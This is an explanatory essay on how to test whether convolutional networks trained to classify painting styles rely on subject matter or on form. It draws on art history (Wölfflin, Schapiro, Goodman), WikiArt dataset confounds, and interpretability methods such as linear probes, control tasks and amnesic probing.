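# Whether convolutional image classifiers rely on subject matter or on form, and how to test it

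## What would it mean for a network to rely on subject matter or on form?

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns the pixels of a picture into a label by passing them through layers of small, learned filters. Computer scientists built the best-known ones to name objects in photographs, and later retrained them to name the styles of paintings, such as Baroque, Cubism or Impressionism. Elgammal, Mazzone and colleagues (2018) did this in *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine*, using 20 styles and 76,921 paintings from WikiArt, an online collection.

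Suppose such a network receives one of Claude Monet's paintings of water lilies and correctly returns "Impressionism". It may have responded to the pond and the lilies, if few paintings under the other labels show them. It may have responded to the short, separate brushstrokes, the soft edges or the greens and violets, or to all of these together. Its training doesn't specify which features to use. The network receives pictures labelled with style names (13,060 of them labelled Impressionism in Elgammal and colleagues' collection) and keeps whatever features help to match pictures to names.

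Subject matter, or content, is what a picture depicts, such as objects, figures, scenes and stories. Form is how a picture is made and arranged, whatever it depicts, and includes colour, line, brushwork, light and composition. Style here is the label the network learns to predict, and it can depend on both. A network that relies on lilies to classify Monet's paintings will probably misclassify his railway stations, and a scholar who takes its answers as evidence about brushwork will be studying subject matter instead.

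### From pixels to a label

A colour picture reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights that slides across the picture. At every position the network multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products, so the sum is high where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. In AlexNet, one of the networks that Elgammal and colleagues used, the first layer's filters measure 11 by 11 pixels, so each has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. One filter might give high sums at vertical edges, another at patches of orange. One filter's sums across the whole picture form a channel, and a layer produces many channels. The network then sets negative sums to zero, because without some such step a stack of these layers could compute only what a single layer can.

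The next layer applies its filters to these channels instead of to the pixels, so it can respond to combinations, such as two edges that meet in a corner. Pooling steps between some of the layers merge neighbouring responses and shrink the maps. Units deeper in the network therefore cover wider regions of the picture. VGGNet, another of the networks in the study, uses 3-by-3 filters throughout. A unit in its first layer covers 3 pixels across, and a unit in its second covers 5. Each pooling step doubles the number of pixels that each later filter adds to this width. By the thirteenth and last convolutional layer, a unit covers 196 pixels of a picture 224 pixels wide. A unit at that depth, unlike one in the first layer, can respond to a whole lily pad on water or to the height of the horizon.

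The last layers work as an ordinary classifier. They condense the responses into one list of numbers, $h$, which is the network's representation of the picture at that point. For each style $k$ the final layer holds a list of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, and it converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The answer is the style with the highest probability. Lilies or brushstrokes can affect it only through $h$ and these weights.

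The network's arithmetic doesn't favour subject matter over form, but the preparation of the pictures may. Most networks of this kind need inputs of one fixed size. Elgammal and colleagues point out that resizing distorts the composition and destroys surface detail that carries information about brushstrokes. If a canvas two metres wide is reduced to 224 pixels across, each pixel covers about nine millimetres of paint, the width of many brushstrokes. Subject matter, such as the lilies, therefore remains much easier to recognise than the brushwork.

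### Training from scratch, pretraining and fine-tuning

Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each of which makes the correct labels slightly more probable. Training from scratch starts with random weights. The usual alternative is to pretrain the network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, which it learns to sort into 1,000 classes of object. The researcher then replaces the final layer with one that has an output for each style and continues training on paintings, a stage called fine-tuning.

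Most painting classifiers start with filters learned by recognising objects in photographs, because paintings are in short supply and pretraining improves accuracy. Elgammal and colleagues had the largest public collection of paintings, but it was still far smaller than ImageNet. Their VGGNet named the right style for 51.6% of test paintings when they trained it from scratch and for 60.1% when they fine-tuned a pretrained one. They warned that a network good at recognising objects need not be good at recognising style, because in their view style is mainly a matter of form and "not necessarily correlated with subject matter".

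### What art historians mean by form

That view has a long history, and its best-known statement is *Principles of Art History* (1915) by the Swiss art historian Heinrich Wölfflin (The Art and Popular Culture Encyclopedia reproduces the English text). The book begins with the painter Ludwig Richter and three friends, who sat down at Tivoli to paint the same landscape. All four resolved to copy nature exactly, but they produced four entirely different pictures. The subject matter stayed constant while the form varied, which is roughly the experiment one would like to run on a network.

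Wölfflin was less interested in the four temperaments than in habits of representation that a whole period shares. He argued that two painters could depict quite different things and still work within one visual scheme. He described the change from the sixteenth to the seventeenth century through five pairs of principles.

| Pair | Sixteenth century | Seventeenth century |
|---|---|---|
| Linear / painterly | Firm outlines separate one object from the next | Edges lose their emphasis and patches of light and dark merge |
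| Plane / recession | The parts lie in layers parallel to the picture surface | The eye relates things forwards and backwards, in depth |
| Closed / open form | The composition is self-contained, with stress on verticals and horizontals | Lines of movement reach out beyond the frame |
| Multiplicity / unity | Each part keeps some independence within the whole | A single theme absorbs or dominates the parts |
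| Absolute / relative clarity | The picture shows every form explicitly | Light, colour and composition no longer serve only to define objects |

On this account, Impressionism is strongly painterly. *Principles of Art History* gives the example of a busy street by Monet, in which no mark on the canvas matches the real shape of the thing it depicts. The street and the water lilies are therefore both Impressionist because of their painterly form, and a network that can recognize the style only when lilies are present is relying on subject matter.

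This strict position matches the strict sense of "formal analysis" that Munsterberg gives in *Formal Analysis*, a description of visual structure that leaves out subject and historical context. The five pairs have weaknesses as a measuring instrument. *Painterly and Planar*, an essay on Wölfflin's method, cites the philosopher Jason Gaiger's argument that the first three pairs imply the last two, in which case the five would not be independent scales. Elgammal and colleagues nevertheless used all five as measures, and found correlations between some of them and the features their networks had learned. The art historian Benjamin Zweig objects to this use in a chapter of Wasielewski and Näslund's *Critical Digital Art History* (2024). Zweig argues that somebody has to decide which paintings count as painterly, and that the computer may then only repeat the theory's assumptions with an air of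 objectivity. Zweig also calls computer vision "a formalist enterprise". That may describe what its users hope for, but a network that recognised Impressionism by its lily ponds would be doing something closer to a crude form of iconography, the study of what pictures depict.

Other scholars never accepted that style is form alone. Bakoš (2020), in *Looking for the Concept of Style*, recounts how critics who tied style to content or expression pressed Wölfflin into concessions. The American art historian Meyer Schapiro, in the essay "Style" (1953), made form central but added quality and expression. Schapiro thought subject matter was usually less distinctive of a period than form, which allows for styles in which subject matter is distinctive. The philosopher Nelson Goodman went further in "The Status of Style" (1975), rejecting the formula that subject is what a work says and style is how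 it says it, because a characteristic choice of what to say can itself be part of a style. Goodman explained style partly through exemplification, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) illustrates with a tailor's swatch. The swatch is a sample of its colour and weave but not of its size, because only some of its properties count in the practice of tailoring. The properties a work can exemplify are likewise not limited to brushwork and line.

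If Schapiro or Goodman is right, a style classifier is not always wrong to use subject matter. *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, although it studies vision-language models, which process pictures together with text, rather than plain convolutional networks. One model assigned a crowded black-and-white print to the Northern Renaissance. The visual patterns associated with that answer included hybrid monsters, which are subject matter, and dense crosshatching, which is form. It would be odd to call using the monsters a mistake. Using subject matter becomes a mistake when the subject no longer indicates the style, as with a Realist painter's pond, or when somebody wants the network's answer as evidence about form in particular.

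### Shape and texture are different terms

Vision researchers instead distinguish between shape (the contours and spatial arrangement of an object), texture (repeated local surface pattern), and colour. Some of the most-cited experiments on object-trained networks set shape against texture, but these two terms do not correspond to subject matter and form.

Contour conveys both subject matter and form. A viewer recognises an oak by its outline, but Wölfflin also used outlines to distinguish the trees of the Dutch landscape painters Hobbema and Ruysdael, even where both had painted the same species. Hobbema's outlines are freer and lighter, while Ruysdael's are slow and heavy. The linear/painterly pair describes whether a picture has firm contours.

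Texture can also belong to either subject matter or form. In a photograph of a cat, it is mostly the animal's fur. In a painting of a cat, it may be fur, brush marks or the weave of the canvas, and a filter tuned to fine parallel lines could respond to any of them. *Principles of Art History* gives an example from the painting of dress. Hans Holbein painted embroidery in its smallest details, while Frans Hals sometimes painted a lace collar as only a white shimmer. The lace is subject matter and the choice between thread and shimmer is form, but a vision researcher would call both texture. Colour can also be either. The green of a lily pad is subject matter, but two painters who both try to copy it faithfully will differ in how warm or cool they make it, and that difference is form.

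Composition has no obvious place in the researcher's distinction between shape and texture. Wölfflin observed that Dutch landscape painters set the horizon low, sometimes giving four-fifths of the picture to the sky, while Rubens set it high. Moving the horizon need not change the shape of any tree or the texture of any field. A finding that a network relies on texture rather than shape therefore does not show whether it uses the layout of a painting. It also does not show whether the network responds to the rippling water or the broken brushwork in the Monet.

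### Encoded, used, preferred

Saying that a network "relies on" some information can mean three things, which need different tests. The information is encoded if someone can recover it from the representation $h$. The standard test is a probe, a simple classifier trained on $h$ while the network stays frozen. The information is used if the network's output depends on it, which researchers test by changing it in the picture and measuring how the output changes. It is preferred if the output follows it when another kind of information points to a different label.

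An invented network shows how far these can come apart. Let its representation hold three numbers: $p$ is 1 if the picture shows a pond, $b$ is 1 if the brushwork is broken into separate strokes, and $f$ is 1 if a human figure appears. It chooses between Impressionism and Realism by the score

$$s = 3p + 2b + 0f - 2.5$$

and answers Impressionism whenever $s$ is above zero. A probe would recover all three properties perfectly, including the human figure, which has no effect on any answer. Water lilies in broken strokes, with nobody in sight, score 2.5. If an experimenter smooths the brushwork away, the score drops to 0.5 and the label stays the same, so a test that only counted correct labels would miss that this network uses brushwork at all.

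When the cues conflict, this network's classification follows subject matter. A smoothly painted pond scores 0.5 and is classified as Impressionism, while a street in broken strokes scores −0.5 and is classified as Realism. But this holds only for cues of that strength. If $b$ measured how pronounced the strokes are, a street with $b = 1.5$ would score 0.5 and be classified as Impressionism. Any experiment with conflicting cues has this problem, because whoever makes the test pictures also decides how strong each cue is.

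Real networks have thousands of such numbers, none of them labeled, and researchers often have to combine methods. Limpijankit and colleagues cut paintings into 16 patches and extracted recurring visual patterns from a model's activations. A linear probe could predict the model's choice of style from these patterns with up to 95% accuracy, which established an association. To test whether the model used the patterns, they blurred the four patches that the probe tied most closely to the correct style. The model's log-probability for that style fell further than when they blurred four random patches, and the difference was statistically significant in almost all settings. The patches clearly mattered to the answer, but a blur heavy enough to hide a lily also hides the brushstrokes that make it up, so the experiment cannot show which of the two the model was using.

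## Why does accuracy at naming styles or painters not answer the question?

Elgammal and colleagues reported that their fine-tuned VGGNet named styles with 60.1% accuracy. A program that always answered "Impressionism", the largest class in their collection, would score about 17%, so the network has learned something about paintings. But it could have learned much of this from subject matter alone, because subjects vary with style and painter. Impressionists painted many rivers and gardens, and Edgar Degas painted many ballerinas. Statisticians call this confounding: subject matter and form vary together, so nobody can infer from accuracy alone which one the network relies on.

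### A worked example

When styles differ in subject matter, a classifier can name them fairly accurately from subject matter alone. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 paintings, 500 are in style A and 500 in style B. Landscapes make up 80% of style A (400 paintings) and 20% of style B (100 paintings). A classifier is told only whether each painting is a landscape, and it answers A for landscapes and B for everything else. It is right about 400 paintings in each style, or 80% overall, without any information about colour, brushwork or composition.

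On a new test set in which half the pictures in each style are landscapes, the same rule labels 250 pictures in each style correctly and scores 50%, no better than chance. It mislabels all 200 of the original pictures whose subject is untypical of their style (100 landscapes in B and 100 non-landscapes in A).

Two more invented classifiers also score 80% on the original collection. One uses only form and is correct 80% of the time, whatever the subject. The other uses both form and subject, and correctly classifies about 95% of the typical pictures and 20% of the untypical ones.

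| Classifier | Original collection | Balanced by subject | Untypical subjects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject only | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Form only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Mixture | 80% | 57.5% | 20% |

If $t$ is a classifier's accuracy on typical pictures and $u$ its accuracy on untypical ones, the two overall scores are

$$\text{original} = 0.8t + 0.2u, \qquad \text{balanced} = 0.5t + 0.5u$$

Untypical pictures make up only a fifth of the original collection, so a classifier can fail on most of them without lowering its ordinary score much. The gap between $t$ and $u$ is more informative than that score, but it doesn't prove that the classifier is insensitive to form. A good classifier should use the subject to decide when the form is ambiguous, as an art historian with a poor reproduction probably would. Untypical pictures may also be untypical in form. For example, an Impressionist who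 paints a still life indoors has less flickering daylight to paint.

### How closely subject and style go together

Karayev, Trentacoste and colleagues (2013), in *Recognizing Image Style*, measured the association between style and subject matter in photographs. They ran object classifiers over 80,000 Flickr pictures with 20 style labels, such as Hazy, Noir and Macro (extreme close-up). Macro was associated with animals, and Long Exposure and Sunny with vehicles. Their style classifier sometimes confused Macro with Bright, apparently because many close-ups showed bright flowers, insects or birds against greenery.

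They also tested 85,000 paintings in 25 styles. The best single set of features came from classifiers for thousands of ImageNet categories and reached a mean average precision of 0.441, where 1 would mean that every painting in a style ranked ahead of all the others. Features from a convolutional network trained on ImageNet scored 0.356, and random guessing scored 0.043. If a long list of guesses about objects predicts style this well, subject and style are probably associated in paintings too. But the evidence is indirect, because a classifier for straw might also respond to short parallel brushstrokes.

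History gives us reason to expect subject matter and style to be associated. *Historic Emergence of Diversity in Painting* (2017) connects the nineteenth-century surge in landscapes with railways and portable paints, which let the Impressionists travel to distant places to work. Learning to separate outdoor scenes from other subjects would therefore help a network separate Impressionism from earlier styles.

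For WikiArt, the direct measurement would be a table of subjects against styles. If $n_{gk}$ is the number of pictures with subject $g$ and style $k$, and $N$ is the total, the best possible classifier that receives only the subject label scores

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_g \max_k n_{gk}$$

In the worked example, this is (400 + 400)/1,000. Published counts often list subjects and styles separately, which is not enough to calculate it. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) lists 14,112 portraits, 13,358 landscapes and 4,602 cityscapes in a version of WikiArt with 81,444 images, and separately lists 13,060 Impressionist and 10,733 Realist works. These totals don't show how many of the Impressionist works are landscapes. The individual records usually have both labels, so a table of subjects by style would be easy to produce.

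### What WikiArt contains

WikiArt is a convenient collection, but it was not designed for this purpose. In a chapter of Wasielewski and Näslund's book, Wasielewski traces it to WikiPaintings, a volunteer site that probably went online in 2011 and lets members of the public add, label and moderate entries. Karayev and colleagues, who took their paintings from the same site, described the people who label them as "a community of experts", but Wasielewski's account suggests that this overstates their expertise.

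The style labels are also different kinds of category. Wasielewski points out that "Renaissance" covers several centuries and many regions, while Impressionism lasted about twenty years and involved a small, close-knit group. The critic Roger Fry coined "Post-Impressionism" in 1910 for painters who reacted against the Impressionists, and the term doesn't describe one common look. "Naïve-Primitivism" combines artists who had no academic training with others who had it and rebelled. Form may give a network little consistent help with a class like that, whatever the network is capable of. (How far art historians agree on such labels is a separate problem.)

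Some style labels are also wrong. Elgammal and colleagues left out Symbolism because WikiArt had filed paintings from various other styles under it, and they judged the remaining labels noisy. They also found a large bias towards twentieth-century art in the data. Their smallest class, Fauvism, had 934 pictures, so overall accuracy depends much more on some styles than on others. Papadopoulou and Michailidis (2026), in *An Overview of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods for Style Classification*, reviewed 39 studies of painting style and raised class imbalance and dataset bias as problems for the field.

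Subject labels, which WikiArt calls genres, also have faults. *Can We Teach Computers to Understand Art?* (2017) notes that the genre mostly follows the topic of the picture, but that the annotation is weak and some labels are arguable. *Biases in Generative Art* (2020) illustrates label bias with the example that one annotator may label a picture "cloudscape" and another "landscape". *WikiART Image Datasets*, an extract of 63,061 WikiArt images on the data-sharing platform Hugging Face, has both labels. It also lists 2,452 works under "sketch and study", which is not a subject. It has 11,628 landscapes but only 1,224 still lifes, which limits how many still lifes a researcher can use when balancing them across styles.

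Duplicates are a further problem. In *The ArtBench Dataset*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2022) found replicas and repeated digitisations of the same work in copies of WikiArt. If one version is in the training set and another in the test set, a network can classify the second correctly because it has memorised the first. Liao and colleagues removed near-duplicates and built a cleaner collection with 6,000 images in each of ten styles, giving less weight to painters with many works. They did not balance subjects within styles, so a classifier trained on the collection could still use subjects such as haystacks and Madonnas to identify a style.

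### Painters are a second confounder

A few painters supply much of WikiArt. *Graph Neural Networks for Knowledge Enhanced Visual Representation of Paintings* (2021) uses a subset of 17,785 pictures by 23 artists, out of a collection of about 76,000. When researchers split such a collection at random into training and test sets, works by the same painter end up in both. A network can then label a new Dalí as Surrealist because the painting resembles the Dalís it was trained on.

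In *Style or Signature?*, Ashton (2026) tested how much accuracy at naming styles depends on recognizing the painter. The test used 320 paintings from four movements, with eight painters per movement and ten works per painter. Ashton passed each picture through a frozen network, found the five pictures with the most similar representations, and assigned the style that most of them had. With CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, this gave the right style for 87% of pictures. When Ashton excluded other works by the same painter from the comparison, accuracy fell to 77%. Accuracy for Impressionism fell only 4 points, from 94% to 90%, but for Surrealism it fell 20 points, to 51%. In the extreme case of Arshile Gorky, whom Ashton counted as an Abstract Expressionist, the method named the right painter for 90% of his pictures but found the right style for only 20% when his other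 works were excluded.

ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet objects, also did worst on Surrealism when the painter's other works were removed (50%, against 81% for Impressionism). Ashton concludes that shared visual form unites Impressionist and Cubist works, while Surrealism depends more on individual painters.

The experiment does not control for subject matter, as Ashton acknowledges. Subject matter alone might explain why accuracy fell so much more for Surrealism than for Impressionism, though Ashton argues that it cannot. Impressionists shared many subjects, so plenty of riverbanks by Sisley and Pissarro remain after every Monet is removed. Surrealists often had subjects of their own, and removing every Magritte takes out most of the men in bowler hats. A network that responded only to subject matter could therefore produce much the same pattern. Holding out whole painters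 is a sensible precaution, but it does not remove subjects that a whole movement shares.

### Four tests that control for subject matter

The easiest check is a subject-only baseline, in which the researcher predicts style from the subject label alone, as in the formula above, and compares the accuracy of those predictions with the network's. A high baseline means that ordinary accuracy is weak evidence of sensitivity to form. If the network beats the baseline, it has used something more than the subject labels, but that may still be subject matter, because a network can distinguish haystacks from Alpine passes even if both are labelled "landscape". The baseline can show that subject matter would help the network predict style, but not that the network uses it.

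A balanced test set contains the same proportions of subjects in every style, so the subject label no longer helps predict the style. If accuracy drops sharply, the network was probably using the subject or something correlated with it. If accuracy stays high, the broad subject can't explain it, although finer differences might. For example, Realist landscapes may contain more ploughed fields and Impressionist ones more sailing boats. Matching at that level of detail quickly uses up the available pictures, and some comparisons are impossible because Color Field paintings include no portraits or landscapes.

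A withheld-subject split changes the training set. In the worked example, the researcher would remove all 400 landscapes in style A from training and then test the network on them. A network that relies on subject matter will assign them to B, since every landscape in its training set belonged to B. If the network assigns them to A, it has learned something about style A that carries over to a new subject, which is good evidence for form. A low score is harder to interpret. In the full collection, 80% of landscapes are in style A, but after the removal, all the landscapes left for training are in style B. This makes subject matter a more reliable cue than it was, so a network trained on the full collection might not fail in the same way.

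Testing on subjects that the training set doesn't show in any style avoids that problem. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) uses a test set in which 51 styles from the training set appear with 3,000 content labels that were absent from it. The images are synthetic, so their makers could choose how to combine style and content, whereas researchers using real paintings are limited to the combinations that exist.

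The remaining test compares painters who painted the same subject. Monet and Renoir, for instance, both painted the bathing place at La Grenouillère in 1869. If the subject is constant, a network that can tell the painters apart must be using form or incidental differences in the materials or photography. However, such pairs are rare, and two painters at the same spot may choose different boats and bathers. Commissioning the pictures makes the subject easier to control.

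### The same water lily, by several hands

In *Discerning the painter's hand*, Ji and colleagues (2021) ran a modern version of the landscape exercise at Tivoli with a class of art students. Nine students each painted a water lily three times from the same photograph. The researchers kept the four students whose paintings were most alike, which made the task harder. They then scanned the surfaces with an optical profilometer, which measures the height of the paint at each point. The maps contained relief but no colour, and each pixel covered 0.05 millimetres.

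Ji and colleagues cut the height maps into square patches and trained an ensemble of convolutional networks to name the painter of each patch. They used two of each student's paintings for training and the third for testing, so the networks could not succeed by memorising a particular canvas. With four painters, guessing would be right 25% of the time. The networks were right 96.1% of the time on patches 10 millimetres wide, and about 60% of the time on patches only half a millimetre, or 10 pixels, wide. A patch that small can't show a recognisable petal, and all four students had painted the same petals.

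Ji and colleagues also ran what amounts to a small withheld-subject test. They trained networks on one region of the paintings, the flower or the background, and tested them on the other, once with the height maps and once with ordinary photographs.

| Training region → test region | Surface relief | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Background → flower | 60% | 27% |
| Flower → background | 80% | 43% |

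Something in the relief carried over between background and flower in both directions, and the obvious candidate is how the students handled the paint. The networks trained on photographs did much worse, and in one direction barely beat guessing. They had probably learned to associate each student with particular colours in the training region, which helped little in a region with different colours.

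The experiment shows that form can be enough to identify a painter, even from a tiny area, but not that ordinary painting classifiers use form in this way. Ji and colleagues had made the subject useless as a cue, so their networks had to find something else, whereas a network trained on WikiArt has both subject and form available. Its input is also much coarser. When a two-metre canvas is shrunk for a standard network, each pixel is about 180 times as wide as one in the height maps, so nearly all the detail inside one of the experiment's 10-millimetre patches would disappear into a single pixel.

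## What can be read out of a network's layers with a probe?

Researchers can examine the representation from which a painting classifier computes its labels, usually with a probe, because the labels alone don't show whether the classifier relied on subject matter or on form.

### How a linear probe works

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the method for image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers because probes take readings at many points in a network without changing it.

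To study a painting classifier, a researcher freezes its weights, passes a few thousand paintings through it and records the activations at every layer. There can be a lot of them. One middle layer of ResNet-50 produces 14 × 14 × 1,024 = 200,704 numbers for each picture. Alain and Bengio condensed each channel to a single number, which leaves 1,024. The researcher then fits a linear classifier to the numbers $h_\ell$ from each layer $\ell$:

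$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The researcher trains one probe to predict the subject (portrait, landscape or still life) and another to predict a formal property, such as whether the handling is linear or painterly. Training changes only $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. The researcher then measures each probe's accuracy on paintings that were not used in training.

When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50 for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The later layers can't hold more information about the picture than the layers that feed them, so the network must have rearranged the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Its own final layer is a linear classifier and needs the information in that form. A probe therefore measures how easy a property is to read at a given layer, and a property that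 the probe misses may still be there in a form that is harder to read.

Comparing subject matter with form raises two further problems. Condensing each channel to one number discards most of the information about where things are, so a probe may miss the composition even if the layer holds it. The accuracies for the two properties are also hard to compare. If a probe is right about the subject for 90% of paintings and about the handling for 70%, the difference may only mean that people agree more readily on what a portrait is than on what counts as painterly. It is safer to compare a probe's accuracy on each property across layers and with its accuracy on the same network before training. The untrained baseline matters because random filters are already useful. Alain and Bengio found that the untrained layers alone reduced a probe's error from 8% to 2% in a small network for recognising handwritten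 digits.

### Control tasks

A probe also has weights of its own, and with enough of them it can learn things that have little to do with how the network organises its information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, a language model. Their probes had to name the part of speech of each word from the model's representation. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed at that only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. They defined

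$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe predicted the real part of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random tag with 71.2%, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was about as accurate on the real task (97.3%) but scored 92.8% on the random one, so its selectivity was only 4.5 and its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher there (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make individual words easier to recognise.

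The method needs some adaptation for paintings. The random labels have to belong to something that recurs, such as the painter, because a label assigned separately to each picture could not be predicted for new pictures. Suppose a probe for painterly handling is right about 85% of new works by painters in its training set. The researcher tosses a coin for each painter, labels all of that painter's works heads or tails, and trains a second probe on those labels. If the second probe scores 80%, selectivity is 5 points, and the first probe may have done little more than identify the painter and give the label it had learned for that painter. With selectivity this low, nobody can tell from the first probe's accuracy whether the representation has the property. Low selectivity doesn't prove that the property is absent, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

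### Testing use by erasing what the probe found

Even a very selective probe shows only that the information is encoded. The network may ignore it, as the invented network ignored human figures.

In a real network too, a probe may read information most easily from tokens that no longer affect the answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. This type of network cuts a picture into patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each one. They took the token for one shape from a picture with two shapes and copied it into the same place while the network processed a picture with one shape. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, although a probe could recover the count from such tokens only poorly. In the last layers, a probe recovered the count with over 90% accuracy,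 but the same swap didn't change the answer.

A more direct test is to erase what the probe found. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property has a list of weights $w$, which defines a direction in the representation. Subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along that direction gives

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

and now $w \cdot h' = 0$, so that probe can read nothing. The researcher passes $h'$ through the rest of the network and checks whether the output changes. One subtraction is rarely enough, since a new probe may find the same property along another direction. A 2026 paper on sequence models, *Refit the Probe* (2026), makes this objection in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

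Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore repeated the step, training a new probe and removing its directions until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words. Removing broad part-of-speech categories took out 264 directions and reduced BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. To check how much damage any deletion of that size would do, they also removed 264 random directions, which left accuracy at 89.7%, so BERT evidently used parts of speech. A probe could also identify the beginnings of phrases, with 85% accuracy, but removing them left BERT's accuracy at 94.2%, compared with 94.0% before. Across six properties, there was almost no correlation between how accurately a probe could identify a property and how much removing it reduced BERT's accuracy.

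Erasure has trouble with correlated properties, which is a problem when the question is about subject matter and form. The invented network's score is $s = 3p + 2b + 0f - 2.5$ for pond, broken brushwork and figure. Suppose that ponds and figures rarely appear together in the sample used to train a probe for figures. The absence of a pond may then count as extra evidence for a figure, giving the probe the weights $w = (-0.6, 0, 0.8)$. A picture of a pond in broken strokes with no figure has $h = (1, 1, 0)$ and a score of 2.5. Erasing the probe's direction turns $h$ into $(0.64, 1, 0.48)$, and the score drops to 1.42. An experimenter would conclude that the network uses figures, but the drop comes entirely from the change in the pond value. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the true property back to the model and retraining the later layers. If accuracy recovers, the erased property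 can account for the damage.

The depth of the intervention matters as well. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a set of pictures that combine birds with land or water backgrounds. They paired each picture with a version that lacked the background cue and, one layer at a time, replaced the activations at the cue's position with those from the version without it. In early layers, this largely undid the cue's effect on the answer. In about 91% of pairs, it stopped doing so beyond some depth, typically 61% of the way through the network. In most pairs, traces of the cue had begun to spread to other positions before that point. So if deleting a pond's activations late in a style classifier leaves the label unchanged, the pond may still have influenced it.

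### When two features predict the label equally well

Subject matter and form both predict style in WikiArt, so it would help to know what a network does when two kinds of information predict the label equally well. This can't be set up cleanly with real paintings. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, did it with artificial pictures, each showing one of ten shapes filled with one of ten textures in one of ten colours. They rendered 100 versions of every combination, 100,000 pictures in all, and could control how strongly any two of the features were correlated.

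Probes could read colour, shape and texture well above chance from the upper layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50 with random weights. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. Training a network to name one feature while the other two varied independently made that feature easier to read, unless probe accuracy was already at ceiling. Training also partly suppressed the other two features, which became harder to read than before training but stayed above chance.

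In the next experiment, two features each predicted the label perfectly, so a network could have learned either or both. After training, one feature was always much easier to read than the other, and it was the one that had been easier to read in the untrained network. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture. When AlexNet learned from pictures in which colour and shape always agreed, a probe could read colour almost perfectly, but shape was harder to read from two of the three layers tested than it had been before training, even though it predicted the label just as well as colour did.

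A network can rely more on an easy feature than on a difficult one that is more reliable. In a further experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on strings of zeros and ones that contained an easy feature and a difficult one. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy one even when the easy one matched only 80% of the time. Here they measured use as well as encoding, by testing the network on strings in which one of the features carried no information. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports a similar effect in photographs. Its experiments with manipulated image backgrounds show that whether vision models, including those pretrained on ImageNet, rely on a feature depends on its availability as well as on how well it predicts the label.

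A network trained on paintings in which subject matter and form are confounded may therefore learn one and largely neglect the other. The experiments don't show which, because the networks favoured colour, and colour can belong to either. Hermann and Lampinen's shapes were also plain silhouettes, far simpler than a Madonna or a haystack. The experiments do suggest that probing a network before training could help predict which it will favour, using little compute. If subject labels are easier to read from the untrained network than formal ones, subject matter probably has an advantage in training.

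### How much of a representation encodes shape, and how much texture?

A probe shows that a property is readable but not how much of the representation it takes up. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, tried to estimate how much for networks trained on objects. They used a style-transfer program to repaint each photograph with five different textures. They could then pair two versions of the same photograph, which share shapes but differ in texture, and pair photographs of different objects repainted with the same texture, which differ in shape.

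The last stage of ResNet-50 represents an image as 2,048 numbers. If one of them encodes shape, its value should be similar for two images that share a shape, whatever their textures. Islam and colleagues measured how strongly each number correlated between the two images across many such pairs, and did the same for pairs that share a texture. They added up the correlations for each property and used the totals to divide the 2,048 numbers among shape, texture and everything else.

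| Network | Shape | Texture | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 349 | 692 | 1,007 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised ImageNet | 536 | 477 | 1,035 |
| BagNet-9 trained on ImageNet | 276 | 841 | 931 |

The network in the second row was trained on ImageNet images repainted in arbitrary styles, so that texture no longer indicated the object. BagNet-9 can use only patches 9 pixels wide, so it can't follow a long contour. The estimates shift in the expected direction for both networks, which suggests that the method measures something real. The shift towards shape in the network trained on repainted images was concentrated in the last two of the five stages.

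The totals are less trustworthy. The figure of 349 for shape is a share calculated from summed correlations, not a count of units that respond only to shape. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on choices such as the size of the baseline. A different method, which counts units that respond to labelled materials, textures and colours, gave 499 for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 instead of 692. The texture figure may also include colour, because repainting two photographs with the same texture tends to give them similar colours.

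Shape can still be present in a layer where texture has the larger share. Islam and colleagues also trained a small read-out module, in effect a slightly more powerful probe, to outline the objects in a photograph from the frozen network's last layer. They scored each outline by its overlap with the correct one, where 100 is a perfect match. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 79.8, compared with 82.2 when they trained the whole network for the task, so the frozen network had nearly everything the module needed. However, a network with random weights scored 58.0, which makes the 79.8 less impressive than it looks on its own.

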